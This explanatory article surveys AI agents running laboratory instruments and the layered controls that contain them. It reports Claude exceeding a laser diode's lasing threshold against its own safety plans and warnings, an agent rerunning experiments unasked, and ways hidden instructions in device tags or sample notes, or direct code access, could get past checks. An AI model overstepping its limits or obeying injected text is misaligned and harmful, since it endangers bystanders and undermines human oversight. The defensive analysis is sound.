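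That set-up took about eight hours, according to noze, and covered the drivers and the software that coordinates them. The researchers also tested six faults, including a missing plate, a rotated plate and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. The checks therefore work for those faults, but the researchers chose the six cases, so the test can't show how many other faults would get through.

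The agent also made a scientific decision without asking anyone. In the first run, the highest concentration, 200 micrograms per millilitre, saturated the measurement and produced a poor curve. The agent discarded the plate, repeated the experiment with a maximum of 100 and accepted the new result.

This was sensible, because a saturated signal hides the shape of the curve. But an agent that can repeat an experiment until the curve looks good could also throw away a correct result that looks odd. A scientist can guard against this by deciding beforehand what justifies a rerun and keeping the data from rejected runs.

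Other laboratory agents have had mixed results. In *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues report that their agents matched expert scientists at calibrating quantum hardware. R&D World reports that AutoLabs, a system that writes instructions for a pipetting robot, produced files that loaded successfully for four of five test experiments, but the robot could complete only two of the five.

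### Three quantum sensing experiments

The agent in *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues, 2026) had more freedom to decide what to measure. The experiments used nitrogen-vacancy centres, which are defects in diamond where a nitrogen atom sits next to a missing carbon atom. These centres can serve as very small magnetic sensors because their brightness changes when microwaves reach their resonant frequency, which depends on the magnetic field.

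An agent running on GPT-5.5 was given the same task three times. It had to find a centre aligned with the magnetic field, then measure T2*, which is how long the centre's spin stays predictable before its surroundings scramble it, and look for signs of a nearby carbon-13 nucleus. The agent chose each measurement, and conventional software checked each request before running it.

| Duration | T2* | Nearby carbon-13 | Human help after the start |
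|---|---|---|---|
| 18.9 hours | 2–3 microseconds | Likely, with a weak or moderate signal | None |
| 6.3 hours | About 4 microseconds | None resolved | None |
| 22.2 hours | About 3 microseconds, under one assumption | Plausible, under the same assumption | Advice on a missed calibration error |

In the 18.9-hour run, the first resonance measurement failed and the agent then lost track of the centre. It correctly treated this as a tracking problem, not as evidence that the centre had no resonance. After rescanning the area, it rejected one candidate and accepted another, whose brightness dropped by about 14% near 3.876 GHz.

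The agent then used a Ramsey measurement, which applies two microwave pulses with a varying delay between them. The results contained a weak extra oscillation that might have come from carbon-13. To check, the agent added a measurement that nobody had asked for. At the field it had measured, a carbon-13 nucleus should rotate about 384,600 times a second. A sequence of eight pulses should therefore pick it up at a pulse timing of roughly

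τ ≈ 1 / (4 × 384,600) ≈ 0.65 microseconds.

The signal did change near that timing, which gave the agent evidence from a second type of measurement. The agent still reported the nucleus only as "likely".

The 22.2-hour run went less well. In a Ramsey measurement, the experimenter sets the microwaves off resonance by a known amount, and the signal oscillates at that offset. If the resonance calibration is wrong by 0.5 MHz, a planned offset of 1.5 MHz produces a signal at 1.0 or 2.0 MHz. The agent didn't consider that the calibration might be wrong and concluded that its data could not settle either question.

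One of the agent's instructions, a note not to take a successful curve fit as proof that a resonance existed, contributed to the error. The agent applied the note too broadly, so it stopped using fits to locate the resonance and relied on the lowest measured point instead. After a person suggested a calibration error, the agent reanalysed the existing data and found a plausible sign of carbon-13.

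Isogawa and colleagues later gave several models the records from five points in this run. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, suggested the missing explanation in 34 of 100 attempts. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in up to 55. Models are improving, but a human adviser would still have been useful.

More reasoning hurt performance on another task because it helped models find explanations even for noise. When GPT-5.5 had to decide whether a measurement contained a resonance, it reported a nonexistent one in 15% of cases at the lowest reasoning setting and 53% at the highest. Requiring it to calculate the expected signal first reduced the error rate at the highest setting to 0.5%.

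People built the apparatus, provided the initial image and wrote the control software. The agent handled the rest of the first two runs, which would otherwise have required someone to keep checking the experiment for hours. A wrong conclusion in this experiment does less harm than a wrong command, because scientists can reanalyse the data, as they did in the third run.

### Wrong physical diagnoses

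At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude coordinated a protein test using a pipetting robot, a robotic arm and a plate reader. Some samples foamed, which caused errors. Claude mistook the errors for software bugs, and R&D World reports that its first response produced more foam. According to noze, Claude kept trying the same well with different settings, which stirred up the liquid further.

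Claude recovered on its own when the robot failed to pick up pipette tips, so it could handle some physical faults. It did worse when the error message didn't reveal the cause. When bubbles later caused errors, Genentech's experts explained the problem and said Claude should move to a clean well and mix less, which it did for the rest of the run.

Better sensors may help with this. In another MHS project, at the company Tetsuwan Scientific, a camera detected bubbles in a tube. The system then looked for other connected devices and proposed spinning the tube in a centrifuge. An agent that detects only a failed liquid transfer has to guess the cause.

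A wrong setting can mislead an agent in the same way. In *I gave Claude a laser*, an experimental physicist connected Claude Opus 4.5 to a cheap laser diode, a power supply and a light meter. In one run, the model left the voltage at zero and raised the current setting to 2.2 A. The light reading never changed, but the model did not investigate. In another run, it read back the actual current at each step, found that it didn't match the setting and identified the low voltage as the cause.

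Agents also struggle with spatial reasoning. Anthropic says Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight because the model learns about the physical world through text and images. Guo and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash pointed to the right object 88% of the time, while GPT-5.2 did so only 17% of the time. A laboratory therefore can't assume a model that writes good control code can also locate a sample.

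Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on programming a robot dog, and it completed four tasks in under 10 minutes. A human team with help from Claude had taken 181 minutes, and a team without Claude had taken 361. Faster programming is valuable, but it also leaves people less time to notice a wrong diagnosis.

### Safety plans that the agent ignored

The laser diode experiment also tested whether Claude could respect a physical limit. A laser diode gives off weak light at low current, and above a threshold current it starts to lase, producing a much brighter beam. The physicist asked Claude to estimate this threshold, which was around 12 mA, without making the diode lase.

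Claude usually increased the current in large steps to find the approximate threshold, then measured more finely. In doing so, it exceeded the threshold it was supposed to stay below. Adding a warning that the beam could harm the eyes of people in the room did not change this behavior.

In six runs, the physicist asked Claude to write a safety plan first. The plans were good: they called for small steps as the light increased and identified milliwatt readings as a sign of lasing. Claude then made the diode lase in five of the runs and avoided it in the sixth only by accident. In one run, it wrote a careful plan and immediately set the current to 50 mA, about four times the threshold.

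Only one run in the series succeeded through good technique. Its prompt gave a typical threshold range of 5–20 mA, an operating voltage of 5 V and a warning that more than 0.5 mW of light probably meant lasing. Claude started at 1 mA, took smaller steps as the light increased and stopped at 11.8 mA, with a reading of 0.385 mW. Specific numbers in a prompt help, but an agent can still exceed them. In a different run with the same 0.5 mW limit, Claude made the diode lase three times.

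This small test used one model, now about a year old, and newer models may follow their own plans better. It still shows a weakness in approving a plan and then letting the agent carry it out unsupervised. A reviewer would have had good reason to approve most of these plans, because the agent made its mistakes while carrying them out.

### Repeated errors at machine speed

A technician who causes a sample to foam will probably notice and stop. If a robot retries every 30 seconds through an eight-hour night, it makes 960 attempts before anyone arrives. Each attempt may use up material and can make the original problem worse.

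A mistake in a script recurs every time the same conditions occur. It can affect every sample until someone notices it, but the repetition then makes it easier to reproduce and fix. An agent's mistakes vary more. With the same prompt, Claude set the laser diode's voltage to 3 V in one run and 5 V in another, and the 3 V run failed.

Speed also lets an undetected error affect more work. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley, works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but people still have to verify and interpret the results. At that rate, a calibration error unnoticed for a day could affect about as much work as a researcher does in 100 days.

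QuEra's program limits the damage by comparing the laser's wavelength with an independent reference after every recovery, so it can't treat a stable but wrong frequency as success. A cap on retries would do the same for the foaming samples by making the agent stop and ask for help.

### Malicious instructions in data

An agent reads manuals, sample notes, file names and error messages as text, through the same channel as its instructions. An attacker can hide an instruction in this data, and the model may follow it. This known weakness of language-model agents becomes more serious when the agent can move or heat something.

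Such an attack could use the tags in MHS, because they tell the agent how to use a device. Suppose someone changes a centrifuge's tag to say that every run must start at full speed. Full speed is within the centrifuge's limits, so the driver would accept the command even if it destroyed the sample. An altered note in a sample database, which the driver never checks, could have the same effect.

Attackers could also bypass the model's judgement. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* warns that a compromised agent, account or driver could send unauthorised commands to equipment. It notes that Anthropic's announcement discusses physical safeguards but gives no details on authentication, user permissions, network isolation or audit logs. Laboratories in the preview therefore need to work out these controls themselves before they connect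 anything dangerous.

### Damage and injury

None of the projects described here reports that an agent damaged equipment or injured anyone. The closest case was when Claude made the laser diode lase despite an explicit warning about people's eyes. With a more powerful laser and someone in the beam's path, the same mistake could have caused an injury.

This record is too small and selective to support an estimate of the accident rate. Experts supervised most of the projects, several used test equipment, and the companies involved chose what to publish. Within those limits, QuEra's 12,500 tuning attempts without a jump to a wrong frequency are good evidence about that laser, but little evidence about a furnace or a robot arm.

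## Can limits outside the model replace step-by-step approval?

Limits outside the model can replace many approvals when the danger is something a sensor can measure, such as temperature, position or speed. They are much less effective when the danger depends on what is in the sample. In a University of Toronto study from November 2026, an agent worked for more than eight hours without a message from a researcher, within limits the researcher had approved in advance.

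Du and colleagues recommend treating an agent as a fallible operator, not as a safety controller. Engineers assume that a human operator will one day press the wrong button, so they build equipment that blocks the worst mistakes, and equipment run by an agent needs the same protection. Du and colleagues want every command to pass through several controls that don't depend on how the model behaves, each able to stop the command before it reaches the hardware.

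### The layers between an agent and a heater

Suppose an agent controls a heater that is safe up to 300 °C, and a calculation error leads it to request 800 °C.

An agent can request only what its tools allow. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which engineers write and review a small set of commands for each device, such as moving to a position or dispensing a volume. The agent can combine these commands into an experiment, but it can't rewrite the code behind them during a run. At the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray analysis system shares 60 tools among five specialised agents. The agent that moves motors has no tool for overwriting files, so a confused instruction can't make it overwrite one.

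This restriction fails if the agent has another route to the equipment. An agent that can run its own code on a computer connected to the control system could open a connection directly, without using the tools. Du and colleagues therefore want such code to run under an account with few privileges, in an isolated environment that can reach only approved files and network services. Passwords should stay inside the tools that need them.

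The tool server then checks the values in the command, as described in the first section, and would block the request for 800 °C. Du and colleagues also want limits on how fast an agent can send commands and on combinations of settings, such as an open X-ray shutter with a sensitive detector in the beam's path.

The read-only gateway described in the first section still blocks changes if the tool server is faulty, and it can log and slow down an agent's traffic without affecting anyone else's. But a gateway that controls only which channels an agent can change would still let the agent set a heater to 800 °C if the heater's setpoint were one of the permitted channels.

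An instrument lock keeps two users from commanding the heater at once. The heater's firmware, the software inside the device, can cap the setpoint at 300 °C no matter where the command came from. Du and colleagues prefer to put limits in the firmware or control system and rely on the tool's code only where that isn't possible.

An interlock can act on a heater's actual temperature instead of the command sent to it. A thermal switch that cuts the power at 320 °C works even if a stuck relay keeps the heater on after its controller has turned it off. An emergency stop lets a person intervene when they notice a problem that no limit covers.

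| Layer | Does it survive a faulty agent? | Does it survive a faulty tool server? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted tools | Yes, if the agent has no other route to the equipment | No |
| Checks on values | Yes, under the same condition | No |
| Read-only gateway | Yes | Yes, but it may limit only the choice of channel |
| Instrument lock | Yes | Only if the control system or firmware enforces it |
| Firmware limits | Yes | Yes |
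| Interlock | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency stop | Yes | Yes, if it acts directly on the hardware |

Layers can still fail together if they share a part. If the heater's controller and its interlock use the same temperature sensor and the sensor comes loose, both receive a reading of 25 °C while the heater keeps getting hotter. A second copy of the same software doesn't solve this problem. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, experience with digital controls in nuclear plants suggests that the main concern is software faults shared by every identical copy. The established defence is a backup with a different design, such as a mechanical thermal switch with its own sensor.

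None of these limits takes the sample into account, so they would all allow 80 °C for a protein that unfolds at 60 °C, as would the range check in the first section. A limit of 55 °C would protect the protein, but someone who knows the sample has to set it. Ren and colleagues do not claim that their system certifies chemical safety or makes every command safe. They leave that to range checks in the drivers, interlocks, laboratory procedures and human approval.

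### Checking a whole script in advance

Range checks are harder to apply when an agent writes code, because one script can contain thousands of operations. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution for experiments on trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in place by electric fields. The first section mentioned this platform's single-use authorization tokens.

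A filter first searches the agent's script for forbidden instructions, such as attempts to start other programs. It then runs the script on a simulator, which lists every operation the script would perform on the hardware. The filter compares each frequency, voltage and pulse in the list with limits the operator has set for each device. If everything is within the limits, the script receives a token and can run. If a value is too high, the filter blocks the script. If the script uses a device with no limits on file, the filter blocks the script and refers it to a person.

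Software has an advantage over a human reviewer in this kind of check because it compares the thousandth voltage as reliably as the first. But the simulator can follow only one path through the script. Suppose a script counts photons and raises a voltage if it finds more than five. The simulator always returns a count of zero, so the higher voltage never appears in the list. Testing every path quickly becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no measurements in a row give 1,024 possible paths and 20 give more than a million.

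The filter rejects scripts that obviously depend on a measurement in this way, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that indirect code can get past it. They also attacked their own filter to find its weaknesses. The problem didn't affect the calibration scripts in their experiments because those scripts fixed every operation in advance.

The filter also stores approvals for scripts that have passed, to avoid simulating them again. If the operator later tightens a limit, a script approved under the old limit can still run until the operator cancels its stored approval. This is another form of stale approval, caused by a change in the rules rather than in the machine.

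Wang and colleagues keep the most hazardous equipment out of the agent's reach. The filter rejects any script that operates the valve or high-voltage line of an oxygen doser. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap has a separate power supply, and the agent has no connection to it. This separation is the stronger protection, because a mistake in the filter can't give the agent control of the oven.

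### The verifier in the quantum sensing experiments

The agent that studied defects in diamond, described in the previous section, ran for up to 22.2 hours under a simpler arrangement. Isogawa and colleagues put the agent on one computer and the instrument controls on another. The agent couldn't reach the instrument drivers and had to request each measurement.

Conventional software, which the paper calls a verifier, checks that no other job is waiting or running, that every number is within its allowed range, and that the request satisfies the hardware safety rules. An accepted request becomes a file in a shared folder. The experiment computer picks up the file, runs the job and writes back its status and results. While a job runs, the agent can analyse data and write notes but can't request anything else from the hardware.

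Running one job at a time prevents the agent's own commands from interfering with each other. It also keeps the agent from queuing 50 measurements based on a bad idea before the first result arrives. The agent can design new measurement sequences, which have to pass the same checks. It can read the control code but needs human approval to change it, because otherwise it could remove a limit that blocked its commands.

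The shared folder is the weak point of such a design. If the agent could put a job file there itself, the experiment computer might run an unchecked request. The experiment computer should therefore verify each file before running it, or the agent's account should not have write access to the folder.

The verifier protects the equipment but does not check whether the agent's conclusions are correct. In the run that needed human advice, the agent first chose a microwave frequency of 3.8759 GHz and later changed it to 3.8765 GHz. Both values were harmless to the hardware, so a range check would not reject the first one.

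### A simple controller that takes over

Some commands are safe when they start but become dangerous later, as a reaction speeds up or an arm nears a wall, so checking them in advance isn't enough. Runtime assurance adds a monitor that keeps checking while the machine runs, and a simple controller that can take over.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it, a capable but unproven controller normally runs the machine, and a simple controller that engineers can verify serves as a backup. The backup takes over when the machine approaches an unsafe region. *GURU* traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Sha and lists later uses in aircraft and spacecraft. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a version in which the capable controller is a neural network.

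Limits outside the model suit AI because nobody has to prove that the model itself is correct. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime enforcement because complete verification of realistic systems with learned components is not yet possible. For example, an agent could choose the temperatures for a reaction while a conventional controller stood ready to cool it.

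The backup has to take over early enough to keep the equipment within its limits. Suppose a mixture must stay below 100 °C, is warming by 2 °C per second, and keeps warming at that rate for 4 seconds after cooling starts. Its temperature will rise another 8 °C, so the backup must take over before the mixture reaches 92 °C. Switching much earlier is safer but interrupts more experiments that would have stayed below the limit.

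The backup also needs an action that is reliably safe. Cutting the power works for an empty heater, but it doesn't stop a reaction that produces its own heat.

### A speed limit for a robot arm

Instead of taking over completely, software can change a dangerous command just enough to make it safe. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, uses a mathematical rule called a control barrier function for this. For an arm moving towards a wall, the rule can be as simple as

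v ≤ α(x_max − x)

Here v is the arm's speed towards the wall, x is its position, x_max is the furthest it may go, and α sets how cautiously it approaches. The closer the arm gets, the slower it must move. With α = 2 per second and 0.1 metres left, the highest permitted speed is

2 × 0.1 = 0.2 metres per second.

If the agent requests 0.5 metres per second, the software reduces it to 0.2. If the agent requests 0.1, the software leaves the command alone until the arm is 0.05 metres from the limit. An arm that always moves at the highest permitted speed closes the gap exponentially:

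remaining distance = 0.1 × e^(−2t) metres

After one second, 13.5 millimetres remain, and after two seconds, 1.8 millimetres. In theory, the arm never crosses the limit.

A real arm follows this curve only if the software updates its speed often enough. If the software checked once a second, an arm moving at 0.2 metres per second would travel 0.2 metres before the next check and end up 0.1 metres past the limit. With α = 2, the checks have to come at least every half second, and in practice much more often, so an ordinary motor controller should run them rather than a language model.

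The arm also has to be able to brake hard enough. If it is moving at 0.5 metres per second, the rule takes effect 0.25 metres from the limit, and the arm then has to slow down at 1 metre per second squared. If its motors can manage only half that deceleration, α has to be 1 per second, and braking has to start 0.5 metres from the limit.

Models of real machines omit some physical effects, so engineers add a safety margin. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a Simplex controller kept its system safe in simulation but needed extra margins on hardware because of effects missing from the model.

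A margin doesn't help if the boundary is in the wrong place. If a colleague leaves a bottle 5 centimetres in front of x_max, the arm can hit it at 0.1 metres per second without breaking the rule. Preventing this requires a sensor that can detect the bottle or a person who checks the workspace before the run.

### Campaign approval in Toronto

Limits of this kind protect the machine in any experiment. Campaign approval adds limits for one experiment. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on real equipment at the University of Toronto. The agent ran an instrument that separates the substances in a sample and measures the mass of their molecules. The goal was to find which oxidant, and how much of it, made the most of an orange dye compound from a simpler starting material.

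The agent proposed six oxidants in four amounts each, and experimental chemists reviewed the design. With four control samples, the design filled 28 small wells on a plate. People prepared the reactions by hand. The agent then chose the order of the measurements, submitted them, interpreted the results and decided which to repeat.

Before the agent could start the campaign, it drafted limits from the researcher's requirements, and the researcher approved them on a single card. The limits specified the objective, the measure of success, the wells the agent could use, the measurement method, the injection volume, and a maximum of 20 injections, each of which is one measurement of one well. The researcher also had to turn on a separate switch that allowed the agent to act. After that, the agent needed no approval for individual injections.

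Software checked every submission against the approved limits. A second program, on the instrument's control computer, checked that the method was on an approved list, that nobody else was using the instrument, and that the queue had room. These checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls in the main campaign room.

| Reason | Requests refused or deferred |
|---|---|
| The agent had repeated an identical call | 3 |
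| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet allowed the agent to act | 1 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes, and the agent usually responded sensibly to them. For example, after trying to inject a sample before it had permission, it posted a request for the researcher to review. The 12 refusals in 465 calls shouldn't be read as a 2.6% error rate, because the calls include reading and analysing data. The refusals are also weak evidence about safety. The checks prevented wasted measurements, conflicts over the instrument and one unauthorised injection, but none of the 12 requests appears to have threatened the equipment or anyone near it.

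The longest period without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes. In that time, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If each injection had needed approval, someone would have had to answer 13 requests or leave the instrument idle.

The campaign produced usable data for 26 of the 28 wells, and the agent flagged the other two as possible failed sample transfers. The largest amount of potassium permanganate gave the strongest product signal. The best results from the next three oxidants were only about 7–8% as strong, and too close together to rank. Three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product, and a separate analysis of the same recordings gave the same top result. But each condition was tested in only one well, so the experiment can't show how much the result would vary if someone repeated the reaction.

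### How well the agent chose its measurements

The researcher asked for every well during the campaign, so the real experiment couldn't test whether the agent made good choices with a limited budget. Liu and colleagues tested this afterwards with 23 simulated campaigns, in which a simulator returned the recorded data for a well only after the agent selected it.

With a budget of one or two injections, the agent never identified the best well. With four, it succeeded in two of three campaigns, and with eight or more it always succeeded. It typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 if the 28 wells are tested in random order. At 15 minutes per injection, this saves nearly two hours, while the agent's reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes per campaign for budgets of 8 to 24 injections.

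Random order is easy to beat. The best well contained the largest amount of its oxidant, so a chemist who started with the wells containing the most of each of the six oxidants would have reached it within six injections. Liu and colleagues don't present random order as a fair comparison, and they didn't test the agent against a fixed plan or a standard optimisation program. The simulations therefore show that the agent made sensible choices on this plate, but not that it chose better than simpler software would have.

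A limit may also change how an agent works. With a budget of 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, the agent went through the wells in order and reached the best one only at injection 21. This was a single campaign, so the result may have been chance, but approving a generous budget to be safe may slow the search.

### What the Toronto study left untested

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. The campaign used 20 injections, which was within the original limit.

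This change was harmless, and the researcher had asked for it. But approval offers little protection if people routinely change the limits without it. Plans often change once results arrive, so campaign software needs a quick way to amend them. It could show the old and new limits side by side, ask for approval again and record who gave it.

Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, so the study provides no evidence that it works. It is a software control that blocks new submissions and keeps the agent from continuing, but it doesn't interrupt an injection already running. That is acceptable for an instrument that can safely finish a measurement, but a furnace or a moving arm needs a stop that acts on the hardware.

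The checks also didn't cover chemical hazards. They could confirm that a well was on the approved list, but not that its contents were safe. In this study, chemists had reviewed the reactions, and the instrument drew only 0.2 microlitres from samples in which the reaction was already over. The worst likely result of a poor choice was a wasted measurement. Liu and colleagues want to let the agent choose which reactions to prepare next, and suggest adding a separate agent to assess chemical hazards before a person approves the limits. The evidence so far supports campaign approval for choosing measurements, but little of it concerns safety when an agent mixes chemicals.

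### Hazards that fixed limits miss

*Safe-SDL* gives the example of an agent that tries to finish a reaction quickly by ordering the equipment to add all of the catalyst at once. Simple range checks would accept the command, because the pump can deliver that volume and the reactor is at a normal temperature. But the reaction would produce heat faster than the reactor could remove it. The result is thermal runaway, in which the rising temperature speeds up the reaction, which produces still more heat.

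A limit on the total volume added doesn't control how fast a reaction releases heat. Suppose a reaction releases 100 kilojoules in total and the cooling system can remove 200 watts. If the heat comes out over one minute, the average is about 1,670 watts, and the mixture heats up rapidly. If slow addition of the same volume spreads the heat evenly over 30 minutes, the average is about 56 watts, which the cooling system can handle.

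*Safe-SDL* proposes simulating such a command before running it. In its example, the simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, the software rejects the command, and the agent instead plans to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The simulation has to include how fast the reaction releases heat. That rate may not be known yet for a new reaction, and a wrong estimate could make a dangerous plan look safe.

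The paper calls this a documented intervention but leaves empirical results from deployment to future versions. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, still describes the Safe-SDL safety gate as proposed and lists its hardware safety statistics as pending. The runaway example therefore explains the danger well, but it is not evidence of how often the system would prevent it.

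The follow-up proposes continuous monitoring of temperature, contact force and the distance between a robot and nearby glassware. If any of these gets too close to its limit, or if sensor data are missing or out of date, the software blocks new actions and starts a planned safe response. This would catch many ordinary faults. But just after someone adds too much catalyst, the temperature may still be normal, and by the time it approaches the limit, cooling may be too slow to help.

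A sensor reading can also be correct without revealing the problem. *Safe-SDL* recounts a case in which an automated synthesis made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended molecule. The mass measurement couldn't distinguish the two, so the system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. The damage was mainly scientific, but the same kind of mistake could put the wrong substance into a hazardous reaction. The remedy was to add a second type of measurement that distinguishes molecules by structure.

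Zhang and colleagues accept that their checks can't cover every hazard, so they want separate controls and human approval for chemical, pressure and biological hazards that the formal rules leave out. They also plan to test the gate by deliberately causing faults and recording how many dangerous actions it stops, how many safe ones it blocks, and how long the equipment takes to reach a safe state. A long period without accidents would be little evidence that the gate works if nothing dangerous had happened to test it.

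Physical design can protect against some reactions that nobody predicted. A reaction using 1 gram of material can release only a hundredth as much heat as the same reaction using 100 grams. A rupture disc, a thin plate that bursts when the pressure gets too high, works even if all the software has failed. A laboratory could have a chemist approve the first small run of each new reaction, measure how much heat it releases, and use the result to set limits for the agent's later runs.

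## What happened where the same task was run in both modes?

Language-model agents haven't controlled equipment for long enough to show what happens when a job no longer needs human approval. Automated building cooling, cars and insulin pumps have much longer records. Most of their controllers are specialised programs rather than language-model agents, so their error rates don't carry over to an agent in a laboratory. These systems are still useful for comparison because people have run them under different degrees of human control for years, sometimes over hundreds of millions of miles.

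Results were often good after the human step was removed. But something else usually changed at the same time, such as the software, the limits or the standard of comparison, so it is hard to tell how much removing the person contributed.

### Google's data centres

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that recommended settings for this equipment. Neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors predicted the building's efficiency under different settings. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid recommending settings that would break an operating limit. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out, so the system ran in analysis-only mode.

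In a test at a live data centre, cooling used 40% less energy with the recommendations on. The effect on the whole building was smaller. Data centres measure efficiency as total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computers. The part of this ratio above 1 is overhead, which fell by 15%, so a site at 1.20 would have gone to 1.17.

Two years later, the software was changing the settings itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, say the idea of automating the changes came from the operators. The operators had learned some better practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The new system chose its actions every five minutes, so operators vetting each one would have had to make 288 decisions a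 day.

Google added safeguards when it took the operator out of the loop. The software discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits that the operators have set. The local control system then checks them again against its own limits. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the plant automatically goes to a neutral state, and conventional rules can take over smoothly. Operators can also end AI control at any time. This arrangement is close to campaign approval, after which the operators act as observers.

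Google also kept the AI within a narrower range than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Savings rose from 12% when direct control began to around 30% nine months later, as the system collected more data.

The 40% and 30% figures were measured differently, so the gap of ten percentage points can't be attributed to operators. The 40% figure comes from switching recommendations on and off at one site. The 30% figure is an average over several sites, measured against their performance before AI control. If operators at those sites were already following recommendations, the baseline already included some of the savings. The limits changed too. A fair test would have alternated between the two modes at the same site, with the same software and limits, and neither article describes one.

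Neither article gives the number of times operators rejected a recommendation or overrode the AI, so the energy figures can't show whether the operators had been catching mistakes. Direct control did clearly remove the work of entering the settings.

### Two commercial buildings

Later trials were much better designed. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a similar controller on a university's cooling plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, software learns from the results of its own actions.

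Every five minutes, the controller considered about 100,000 combinations of settings. Several neural networks predicted the effect of each one, and the spread of their predictions served as a measure of uncertainty. The controller kept a combination only if

predicted value + α × spread ≤ limit

where α sets how cautious it is. Suppose the chilled water must stay below 10 °C and the networks predict 9.4 °C with a spread of 0.4. With α = 2, the cautious estimate is 10.2 °C, so the controller discards that combination even though the prediction itself is within the limit. From the remaining combinations, it usually chose one with low predicted energy use. Sometimes it deliberately tried a less certain one in order to learn.

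The building's own control system checked the chosen settings and could change them. If no safe action remained, the old rules took over, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

For three months at each site, the AI and the existing rule-based controller ran on alternate days. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each switch so that cold water left over from one controller wouldn't affect the other's results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The AI used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building, and it kept to the comfort and equipment limits about as well as the rule-based controller did.

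These savings are smaller than Google's, but that doesn't necessarily mean the controller is worse, because engineers had already tuned the rules it was compared against. Suppose a plant uses 100 units of electricity, tuning the rules cuts that to 88, and an AI cuts it to 77. The AI's savings are 23% compared with the plant's original use, but 12.5% compared with the tuned rules.

| System | Who changed the settings | Compared with | Saving |
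|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Operators, following recommendations | The same site without recommendations | 40% of cooling energy |
| Google, 2018 | The AI | Performance before AI control | 12%, later about 30% |
| University | The AI, on alternate days | Tuned rules | 9% |
| Mixed-use building | The AI, on alternate days | Tuned rules | 13% |

Both controllers in the trial were automatic, so alternating between them shows how much the AI improved on the rules, not what happens when an operator stops approving its choices.

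The human work went into specifying limits in advance, which is much harder for a facility manager than looking at a situation and saying whether something is wrong. Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the results, such as temperatures. At times the limits conflicted and left no permitted action, so engineers had to go back to the managers to work out which ones they really needed. Some limits were so tight that the old control rules broke them as well.

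People also kept full control of the order in which the chillers switch on and off. That order can change only every few weeks, which was too slow for a controller that learned from five-minute steps.

### Cars with and without a supervisor

Driver-assistance systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise steer, brake and accelerate while a driver watches the road. Engineers call this Level 2. The driver observes rather than approving each movement, and so is prone to the attention problems that the Tempe crash exposed. At Level 4, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as within one city, and nobody has to watch. Waymo runs taxis at this level.

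Official US data don't allow a comparison of crashes per mile at the two levels, which would be the first step in finding out whether the attentive driver helps. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes at Level 2 and above, but not miles driven. The roads also differ. Super Cruise and BlueCruise work mainly on highways, while the studies of Waymo exclude freeways. Drivers can also switch assistance off when conditions get difficult, and those miles then count as ordinary driving.

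A closer comparison comes from San Francisco, where companies including Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, ran automated cars both with and without a safety driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares both kinds of operation with trips by Uber drivers in the same city.

| Driving in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
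|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers | 139.0 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Automated cars with a safety driver | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Driverless Waymo cars | 1.0 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Driverless Cruise cars, unpaid rides | 0.5 million | 27 | 58.6 |
| Driverless Cruise cars, paid rides | 0.3 million | 17 | 63.9 |

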